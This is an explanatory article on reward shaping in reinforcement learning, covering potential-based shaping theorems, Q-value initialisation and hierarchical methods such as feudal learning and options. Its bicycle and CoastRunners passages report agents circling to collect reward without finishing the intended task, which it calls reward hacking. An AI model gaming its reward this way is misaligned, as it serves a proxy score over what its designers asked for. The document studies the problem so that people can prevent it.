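# Learned and layered reward signals in reinforcement learning

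## Rewards, values and the problem of rare feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, but over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that has brought more reward. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

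Reinforcement learning works best when rewards come often, but in many tasks they are rare. A robot assembling a machine may earn nothing until the last screw is in. Since the 1990s, researchers have added extra rewards for making progress, finishing one part of the task, or seeing something new. Some of these extra rewards are now learned, or come from a second model that grades the agent. All of them raise the questions of how much faster the agent learns and what the extra reward determines about its final behaviour.

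### How an agent learns from reward

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the agent's position in a maze. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *task reward* $r_t$ is the number the agent receives at step $t$ for doing what its designers want. It defines the task, and designers use it to judge the final behaviour. Many papers call it the extrinsic reward.

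Agents usually care about the total over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 does the shrinking, and the discounted total from step $t$ onwards is the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation for taking action $a$ first. An agent that knew the true $Q$ for the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest number. It has to estimate those numbers from experience, and the classic way of doing so is Q-learning. After each step from $s$ to a new state $s'$, the algorithm corrects one entry in a table:

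$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the brackets, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action, add up to a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a column of three squares, a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom, and $\gamma = 0.9$. All entries start at zero. In the first episode (one attempt, from start to finish), the agent wanders up and down before it reaches the end, and only the last square's entry changes, to 1. The value then spreads back one square per episode, so the middle square's entry becomes 0.9 in the second episode and the top square's becomes 0.81 in the third.

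The other main family of methods adjusts the policy directly. If the parameters $\theta$ set the policy's probabilities and $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of an episode, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G_0 \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. In its simplest form, the algorithm plays an episode and then raises the probability of every action the agent took, in proportion to the return. Both formulas have the same weakness. If an episode gives no reward, the return $G_0$ is zero and the policy does not change. A Q-table that starts at zero also stays at zero.

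### The key, the door and the goal

A *sparse reward* is a task reward that is zero almost everywhere. A standard example is DoorKey, a small grid puzzle from the MiniGrid collection. The agent starts in a room with a key. It must pick up the key, unlock a door in the dividing wall, and reach a green square on the other side. In the simplest version, it earns 1 at the green square and 0 everywhere else. (The official reward, documented by the Farama Foundation, shrinks with the number of steps taken, from nearly 1 for a very fast solution to 0.1 for one that uses up the step limit.) Neither picking up the key nor unlocking the door earns anything, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Researchers still use this small, old puzzle. It appears in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026),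 and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) has its own key-and-door grid with a reward only at the goal.

Suppose each room has 20 squares and the shortest solution takes 18 actions. Only five actions have any effect: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, and toggle the door. An agent that chooses among them at random will produce the exact 18-action solution about once in $5^{18}$ (3.8 trillion) attempts.

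That estimate is far too pessimistic, because a wrong turn in this puzzle does not end the episode. With 20 squares and four directions to face, the agent can be in about 80 different positions in the first room. At most four of them face the key, and the agent then has a one-in-five chance of choosing "pick up", so it should get the key about once in 100 steps. Only one position faces the door, so opening it takes about 400 steps. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the fact that the door-opening action works in only one state as one reason the task is hard. Finding a goal in the far corner, with both rooms now open, takes roughly another 400 steps. If episodes stop after 100 steps and the three waits are treated as independent, the agent reaches the goal in about one episode in 140. Doubling the length and width of the rooms makes each wait four times longer and cuts the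 chance to about one in 7,000. Both figures are probably overestimates, since random steps tend to leave the agent near where it began.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) includes an agent that picks actions uniformly at random in an easier MiniGrid puzzle, where the only task is to unlock a door. Its success rate was 0.00, with episodes running to 70 steps.

Rare rewards are a much worse problem when a single mistake ends the episode. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode, with a reward only at the far end. Before its first success, the agent has no information about reward. If it chooses at random and needs 20 correct choices in a row, it will take about a million episodes to see its first reward. Much of this delay comes from searching without direction.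 On a similar problem of size $N$, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that an agent which assumes the best about anything it has not yet tried learns the best policy within $N$ episodes. A signal that gives the search some direction could therefore, in principle, greatly reduce the experience an agent needs.

Even after the agent finds the reward, it must work out which actions led to it. This is the *credit assignment* problem. If the agent reaches the green square after 90 steps, the policy gradient above raises the probability of all 90 actions, including the turns on the spot and the bumps into walls, and needs many more successes before the useless ones average out. Q-learning is better at separating useful actions from useless ones, but it is slow. On an 18-step route, it takes about 18 successful episodes to propagate the reward back to the first action.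 Murphy describes multi-step versions of the update that propagate it faster, but they also have no reward to propagate until the agent first succeeds.

### Task reward, value and auxiliary reward

An *auxiliary reward* is any reward used in training other than the task reward. For example, a designer might add a reward of 0.1 for opening the door. After some training, the agent's value function will also give a high number to standing in front of the door with the key in hand. The reward and the value are easy to confuse because both are numbers that push the agent towards the door.

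In Clark Hull's drive theory, a *primary* reward is innately rewarding, such as food for a hungry animal. A *secondary* reward is an initially neutral thing that has become rewarding because it predicts a primary one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues apply this distinction to reinforcement learning in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The reward function corresponds to primary reward, and the value function, a learned prediction of reward, is the basis of secondary reward.

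Singh and colleagues argue from animal evidence that the reward for curiosity is primary, a direct product of evolution, rather than a secondary reward learned because exploring leads to other rewards later. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. And a secondary reward loses its power unless the animal keeps experiencing it together with the primary one, whereas the chance to explore keeps its power without any such pairing. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the machine counterpart of this reward, *intrinsic reward*, as primary too.

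The same test applies to the door. Suppose the designer moves the green square into the first room. The door no longer leads to the square, so the value of standing in front of it falls as the agent keeps learning. The bonus of 0.1 doesn't change, and the agent keeps opening the door to collect it. In the Q-learning formula, the bonus enters as $r$, while the value enters through the term that predicts future $r$. This distinction holds even when an auxiliary reward is itself learned, as many now are, because the algorithm still treats the reward as something to obtain rather than a forecast to correct.

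"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are less clearly defined. An animal's brain generates all its reward signals, including the one for food, so Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, reject defining the terms by whether a reward comes from inside or outside the agent. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, distinguish them by purpose. An extrinsic reward belongs to a particular problem, while an intrinsic reward exists to make learning easier across many. This definition is more useful for machines, although Singh and colleagues see a continuum without a sharp boundary.

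### Where a second signal enters

The simplest way to use an auxiliary reward $F$ is to add it to the task reward $r$, so that the agent trains on $r + F$. But the best policy for this sum may not be the best policy for the task. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 each time it picks up the key, and can also put the key down. In a 100-step episode it can earn 5 by picking up and dropping the key 50 times, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Barto and Şimşek warn that an agent may pursue its intrinsic goals at the expense of the extrinsic one, and suggest making the intrinsic reward fade or confining it to an early phase of training. Another remedy is to compute $F$ from a "potential", which provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

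A designer can also replace the task reward with the auxiliary reward during training and use the task reward only to evaluate the result. An agent with limited time or a poor memory may do better on the task when it trains on a different reward.

Some agents have parts that learn separately, so a reward signal can train one part alone. The usual part is an *option*, a behaviour that lasts several steps and has a rule for where it may start, a policy, and a rule for when it stops. If the option is "fetch the key", a *subtask reward* of 1 for having the key trains its policy. Barto and Şimşek, who use the older name pseudo-reward, stress that this reward does not directly influence what the agent as a whole does. The level above, which learns from the task reward, still chooses whether to fetch the key.

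The last possibility is a signal that scores the reward itself, called a *meta-reward*. One trains an agent on a candidate reward function, then scores that function by how well the agent does. Barto and colleagues call the scoring rule a fitness function and search for the reward function that maximizes an agent's expected fitness. This involves two nested learning processes. The *inner loop* trains the agent on a given reward function, and the *outer loop* changes that function according to how well the agent did.

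### Speed and flexibility

*Learning speed* is the number of steps or episodes an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. The choice of level matters. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) counts a chain problem as learned only after one hundred episodes with the best possible reward, while *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts the episodes until the agent first reaches the reward. By the second measure, a purely random policy beat a standard learning agent that acted at random only part of the time. Within 5,000 episodes, the random policy solved a chain of length 11 and the learning agent solved one of length 8, even though a random policy never improves. An extra reward can likewise lead to an earlier first success without speeding up reliable success. Learning a reward also takes experience, which should be included in the count.

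*Flexibility* has three senses here, and a method can have one without the others.

The first requirement is that an agent maximizing the reward can still learn the best policy for the task. The bonus for picking up the key fails this requirement because the agent earns more reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key than by finishing the task.

The second is that what the agent learned still works when the task or the environment changes. Reusable skills can help. An agent that has learned to fetch keys has a head start on any puzzle with a key in it, and Barto and Şimşek expect such skills to make later problems much quicker to learn.

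The third is that the knowledge can pass to a different agent. The obvious method is to copy a trained network, but that requires the new agent to share the old one's design. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) carries policy and value weights from one grid puzzle to the next, and has to keep the input size the same throughout. A reward for "the door is open" is easier to transfer, because any agent can train on it if its environment can detect an open door. But the reward may not suit the new agent as well. Barto and colleagues define the best reward relative to a particular agent, and a reward that makes up for one agent's weakness may be no use to an agent without that weakness.

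A bonus of 0.1 that the agent can collect only once, for first opening the door, passes the first test but fails the second. Every route to the green square goes through the door, so without discounting, the bonus adds 0.1 to every successful route, and reaching the goal is still the best thing to do. If the green square were in the first room, the direct route would earn 1, while a detour to open the unneeded door would earn 1.1.

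## Hand-made shaping rewards and when they leave the best policy unchanged, 1990s to 2003

Animal trainers have long rewarded partial progress, a method the American psychologist B. F. Skinner called shaping. In 1943 he and two colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They waited to reward its first swipe, but none came, so they rewarded anything that slightly resembled one, such as looking at the ball, and then only movements that were closer to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was hitting the ball hard.

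Robot researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Maja Matarić (1994) designed graded rewards for robots, based on estimates of their progress. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1997) turned an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot while it worked. In reinforcement learning, a *shaping reward* is an auxiliary reward added to the task reward to mark progress towards the goal. The name comes from psychology, but Skinner stopped rewarding a look at the ball once the pigeon could do better. A shaping reward is usually a fixed formula, so it keeps rewarding the early steps long after the agent has mastered them.

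### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing needed no shaping reward. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance using only a penalty for falling over. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. Its longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

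A penalty for falling works well for a beginner, who falls all the time, but a reward for arriving does not, because the goal was a kilometre away and a rider who falls after 7 metres never reaches it. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for driving towards the goal, at first with no penalty for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned reward for the half of each lap when it was heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the other half.

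The later versions did reach the goal, but not efficiently. *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2003) reports that the agent took 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. Even then it tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away.

The reward was only part of the problem. How much a shaping reward speeds up learning also depends heavily on the agent that receives it. Martin tried very simple policies, each a weighted sum of the state variables with random weights. About one in 180 reached the goal consistently, and over half of those took a path within 1% of the best reported length, so a few hundred random guesses would have done better than 4,200 episodes of learning. Better algorithms also made the shaping reward unnecessary. Randløv and Alstrøm had used two neural networks, one to balance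 and one to steer. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers some twenty years later trained a single agent to do both jobs without shaping.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes similar circling by an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. Behaviour that earns a high training reward but fails the intended task is called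 *reward hacking*. Murphy gives a similar example from simulated soccer, where an agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a shaping reward that was not "potential-based", a form explained below. That is a fair explanation of the circling, but a potential-based reward would not have been enough to fix the boat's behaviour, because the agent had no separate reward for finishing the race. Potential-based rewards can only help an agent towards an existing task reward.

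### Paying for a change in potential

The bicycle and the boat both found a loop that pays. Suppose that moving from place A to place B counts as progress and pays 0.1, that moving back pays nothing, and that $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that goes back and forth forever collects 0.1 on every second step, which is worth

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

If reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, the agent does better by never going there.

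The obvious repair is to charge the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

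In the example, let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 0.1$. Moving from A to B now gives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.099$, and moving back gives $-0.1$. The return trip comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to $-0.099$, and the loop adds exactly 0. Similarly, if holding the key in DoorKey has a potential of 0.1, dropping it cancels the bonus for picking it up, after discounting.

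The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that a shaping reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses for $\Phi$. One way to prove it is to add up all the shaping rewards that an agent collects as it passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

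Over $N$ steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remain. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term goes to zero as $N$ grows. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

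Klassen points out that shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping reward is also nearly optimal without it. The new action values are $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the order of the actions does not change.

The theorem guarantees that even an unhelpful potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is $\Phi = V^*$, the value of each state under the best policy. In a task without randomness, the original and shaping rewards for the best action in any state then add up to 0, and those for any worse action add up to less. The agent can see immediately how much reward a mistake loses, instead of waiting for the end of the episode. But a designer who knew $V^*$ would already have solved the task, so in practice the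 potential is a rough estimate. Designers originally wrote these estimates by hand, though vision-language models can now supply them too.

Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in a grid where every step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They used the negative distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves, as the potential, and also tried half that amount. In a harder grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose by the same amount with each flag. They report substantial reductions in learning time.

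### Other rewards that do no harm

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any shaping reward without the potential-based form, there is some environment in which adding it makes the wrong policy best. The same reward may be harmless in other environments. They limit the claim in their abstract with the words "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", where MDP (Markov decision process) is the formal name for a task with states, actions and rewards. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has to use a potential to be safe, but one who knows more may have other options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in any given task.

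For example, the one-time bonus for opening the door in DoorKey is not potential-based, but it does harm only if the green square is in the first room, because it then rewards a needless detour to open the door. With a potential of 0.1 for "the door is open", the agent would still get 0.1 for opening it but would lose the same amount at the end of the episode, so the detour would earn nothing extra wherever the green square was.

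### Why the last step matters

The theorem requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends, a condition designers can easily overlook. Otherwise, if the episode stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return because discounting has not shrunk it to zero. This term depends on where the agent finished, so it can change which policy is best.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. The first gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential and $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the first gives a total reward of 990 and entering the second gives 109.9, so the agent learns to go to the wrong one. The same happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

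Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step is then $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, and the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$ as before. An earlier idea was to give no shaping reward on the last step, but that fails because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier. Grześ's rule also applies when a time limit cuts the episode short. The state the agent is in at that point counts as final for that episode, but it keeps its normal potential in any episode that passes through it.

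Even a constant reward can change the best policy. Adding 0.1 on every step is the same as giving every state a potential of $0.1/(\gamma - 1)$, or $-10$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. In a task that never ends, this has no effect on the best policy. If the task ends at the goal, potential-based shaping would add 10 on the final step, but the plain constant adds only 0.1. An agent that avoids the goal forever then collects a discounted total of 10 from the constant, which can easily exceed the reward for reaching the goal.

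### Shaping as a better first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. The first starts with a table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards based on a potential $\Phi(s)$. The second receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts at $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts throughout learning.

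The proof is by induction. Let $\Delta Q(s,a)$ be the total change in an entry so far. It is zero for both agents at the start, so suppose that it has been equal up to some later step. The first agent then corrects its entry in proportion to the error

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Delta Q(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

and the second in proportion to

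$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s') + \Delta Q(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

In the second line, $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, so it can move outside the maximum, where it becomes $\gamma\Phi(s')$. The two errors are therefore equal, and the next update changes both tables by the same amount.

The agents also behave alike, because their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, and most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values. These rules include always taking the highest-valued action, usually taking it but sometimes acting at random, and the common "softmax" rule, which picks higher-valued actions more often.

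Murphy's column of three squares shows the effect. The true values from top to bottom are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose an agent's table starts with each square's true value for both "up" and "down". If the agent goes up from the middle square, its new estimate for that action is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, which is 0.171 below the starting value. Going down leaves the estimate at $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. After one wrong move, the agent therefore prefers to go down from the middle square, even though it has never reached the reward. An agent that starts at zero and uses the same values as a potential receives a shaping reward of $-0.171$ for going up and 0 for going down, so it learns the same preference after the same move.

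Adding a potential has the same effect as starting Q-learning from a different table of values, which explains why the final policy stays the same. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any starting table, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls in the right way. The potential can still make learning the best policy much faster or much slower.

Wiewiora advised skipping the shaping reward and writing the potential directly into the table as its starting values. A neural network has no table entries to fill in, so shaping remains a convenient way to give it a first guess, though Murphy notes that the exact equivalence between the two methods is proved only for tables. The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training.

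Wiewiora cites earlier work on how starting values affect the time an agent needs to find a goal. If the values are too low, this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, it grows only polynomially, because the actions the agent tries turn out worse than estimated and it switches to untried ones. A potential that underrates the states on the way to the goal could therefore be worse than no shaping at all.

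### Scale, starting values and small steps

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how badly a poor choice of initial values can affect learning, even with the ideal potential, $V^*$. In a 25-by-25 grid, an agent given this potential failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps when every entry in its table started at 1 or at $-1$. When the entries started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and changing the starting value by just 0.01 fixed this. Wiewiora's result helps to explain the failures. A table that starts at 1 with this shaping reward is equivalent to one that starts at $V^* + 1$ without shaping. Every estimate is too high by 1, so the agent has to try all the actions, often several times, to find that out.

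Müller and Kudenko derive a condition for the first update to change an action's value in the right direction. If every Q-value starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$, trying an action raises its value only when the task reward plus the shaping reward is more than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. The first update should therefore raise the value of steps that increase the potential, but not of steps that reduce it. If the starting values do not match the rewards, it can raise the value of both kinds of step or of neither.

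Fixing this by making the potential larger causes trouble at the goal. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and the potential there is zero, the shaped reward for the last step is $1 - \Phi(s)$, which is negative when the potential in the square next to the goal is above 1. If the agent's table starts at zero, then after finishing once it rates the finishing move below moves it hasn't tried. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the potentials therefore have to fit within a range of 1.

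Adding a constant to the potential works better. Müller and Kudenko add $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every state except the final one, which changes the reward on every step before the last by $b$. To remove the mismatch, they set $b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r$, where $r$ is the ordinary task reward for a step. They test this on a grid with a reward only at the goal, using distance to the goal as the potential and starting Q-values of $-1$, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching $b$ leads to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The theorem applies to all the runs, including the failed ones, because it describes the best policy and not how long an agent takes to find it.

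The constant causes a problem when the task gives a reward of $-1$ for every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a table that starts at zero, the matching shift is $-20$, so the agent receives about 20 on the last step of every episode, even when it has only run out of time. Some runs learned the route very quickly, but others never did because the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

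Adding a constant to the potential also helped neural networks. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Of the constants they tried, only 0 and 1 led to reliable solutions, and 1, which cancels the penalty, gave the best ones. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. There, shaping with constants of 0 or less worked better than training without shaping, while positive constants left the agent almost unable to do the task.

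The discount factor can also cause shaping to penalize slow progress. Suppose a state has a potential of 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Staying there earns a shaping reward of $-0.005$, and a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.005 also earns a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko make the potential grow exponentially, so that whether a step earns a positive reward depends on how much progress it makes and not on how high the potential already is.

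### A humanoid that learns to run

Time steps are usually short in robotics, where a controller may act a hundred times a second. Robot designers mostly ignore the theorem and reward the agent directly for being in a desirable state, such as standing upright, instead of for a change in potential. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds.

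All the agents received the same basic rewards for following commands, moving smoothly and not falling. One group received only these, while a second also received direct rewards for keeping the body upright, holding it 0.6 metres above the ground, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. A third group received potential-based rewards built from the same three measures. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared them on the basic rewards alone.

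The potential-based agents learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. The potential-based agents' results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for no shaping. Potential-based and direct rewards differed more when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based agents still performed well, but agents with heavily weighted direct rewards pursued those rewards at the expense of running. A large reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways. Engineers may value a shaping reward that works without careful tuning more than a small gain in speed.

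These agents did not use the exact form of the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that the discount in the shaping reward made training unstable, so they used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the agent still discounted future rewards by 0.99. This loses the guarantee, but the change in reward is small. The new reward equals the exact one plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, which is 1% of the direct reward. In the example with A and B, going back and forth forever would be worth about 0.05, compared with 5.03 for the original bonus.

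The shaping terms still affected how the robot ran. Without them, it often fell in fast turns and often ran with its legs turned inward, probably because that stance kept it from falling early in training. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent that learns a good policy but not the best one can end up with a different gait depending on how it learned.

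Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential-based form wherever possible, but one of their measurements suggests why designers may still want direct rewards. Agents given a direct reward for a height of 0.6 metres ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, while agents given the same measure as a potential averaged 0.639 metres. If the designer meant the height only as a hint, the higher average is fine, and those agents did better on the basic rewards. If the robot has to stay at 0.6 metres, for example to fit under something, height is part of the task and belongs in the task reward.

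## Separate rewards for separate subtasks, 1993 to 2003

A shaping reward goes to the whole agent, which learns one policy from the sum of that reward and the task reward. In the 1990s researchers also tried dividing the agent into parts. One part of a DoorKey agent could learn to fetch the key, another to open the door, and another to walk to the green square, each receiving its own subtask reward when it finished. The part that fetches the key would receive its first reward after about 100 random steps, long before the agent solved the whole puzzle.

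The general name for this is hierarchical reinforcement learning. Its main risk is that a part trained only on its own reward has no incentive to avoid choices that make the other parts perform worse.

### Managers that pay for obedience

Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), arranged Q-learners in a hierarchy. Each manager sets a task for a sub-manager and rewards it for completing that task. Only the lowest level moves the agent. They tested the idea in a maze, which they divided into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single squares. A manager in the middle levels can order a sub-manager to move north, south, east or west into the next area, or to search for the goal inside the current one.

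Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out an order even if the order was a mistake. If the order is to go east but the goal lies to the north, the sub-manager earns its reward for taking the agent east and earns nothing for wandering north, even if it happens to find the goal. The lower ranks can therefore learn to get around the maze before the agent has ever reached the goal.

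*Information hiding* keeps each manager's table small. The table for the manager of one quarter of the maze depends only on which of its four sub-areas the agent is in and which of the five orders the manager has received, which makes 20 combinations in a maze of 1,024 squares. The manager has no information about the orders its own manager received or how the lower ranks carry out its commands.

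Dayan and Hinton compared this agent with ordinary Q-learning in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The feudal agent was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searching the wrong areas. Later it learned much faster, since a single high-level order could send it straight to a distant part of the maze. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the agent was again slow at first because it kept searching the old place, but its lower ranks could still find their way around. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal agent pulled ahead sooner when the maze was more complex. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune the learning settings, so the exact size of its lead means little.

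The feudal agent also learned some poor moves. The way the areas divided the maze led it to go north at one square when south would have been better. It had to learn to carry out every order a manager might give, including useless ones, so Dayan and Hinton expected the method to suit environments where the tasks change.

### Options: choosing behaviours instead of single moves

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined a more general building block, the option, which can be used in tasks that do not divide naturally into areas as a maze does. An option has a set of states where it may start, a policy, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that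 lasts one step, so an agent can use the same table to choose between single actions and longer behaviours.

Q-learning needs only a small change to handle options. If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and stops $k$ steps later in state $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted sum of the task rewards over those $k$ steps, and $\gamma^k$ discounts the next value for the time the option took.

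This update carries reward backwards one option at a time instead of one step at a time. Suppose an agent solves DoorKey in 18 steps using three options that last 5, 6 and 7 steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. The first success sets the value of the last option to $0.9^6 = 0.53$. The second success sets the value of the middle option to $0.9^{12} = 0.28$, and the third sets the value of the first option to $0.9^{17} = 0.17$. The reward therefore reaches the start of the route after three successes, while ordinary Q-learning would need about 18.

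Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms joined by four hallways. A move went in the chosen direction two-thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In each room, the agent had two ready-made options, one leading to each of the room's two hallways. One version of the agent could choose only single moves, another only hallway options, and a third both.

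When the goal was in a hallway, both agents with options reached it much sooner than the agent without them, even in the first episode, and they kept their lead. When the goal was in the middle of a room, they again found it much faster at first, but the agent with only hallway options ended up worse than the others. None of its options stopped at the goal, so it could only run between hallways until a misdirected move happened to land it there. The agent with both options and single moves did not have this limit, although its advantage was smaller than with the hallway goal.

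These learning curves leave out the training needed to learn the options, because Sutton and colleagues wrote the hallway policies themselves. In a separate experiment, they showed how an agent could learn those policies from subtask rewards. Each option earned 1 for stopping in its target hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. The agent moved at random, with no goal and no task reward. Q-learning can learn about one behaviour while the agent follows another, so the same random walk could train all eight options. Their learned values came close to the correct ones.

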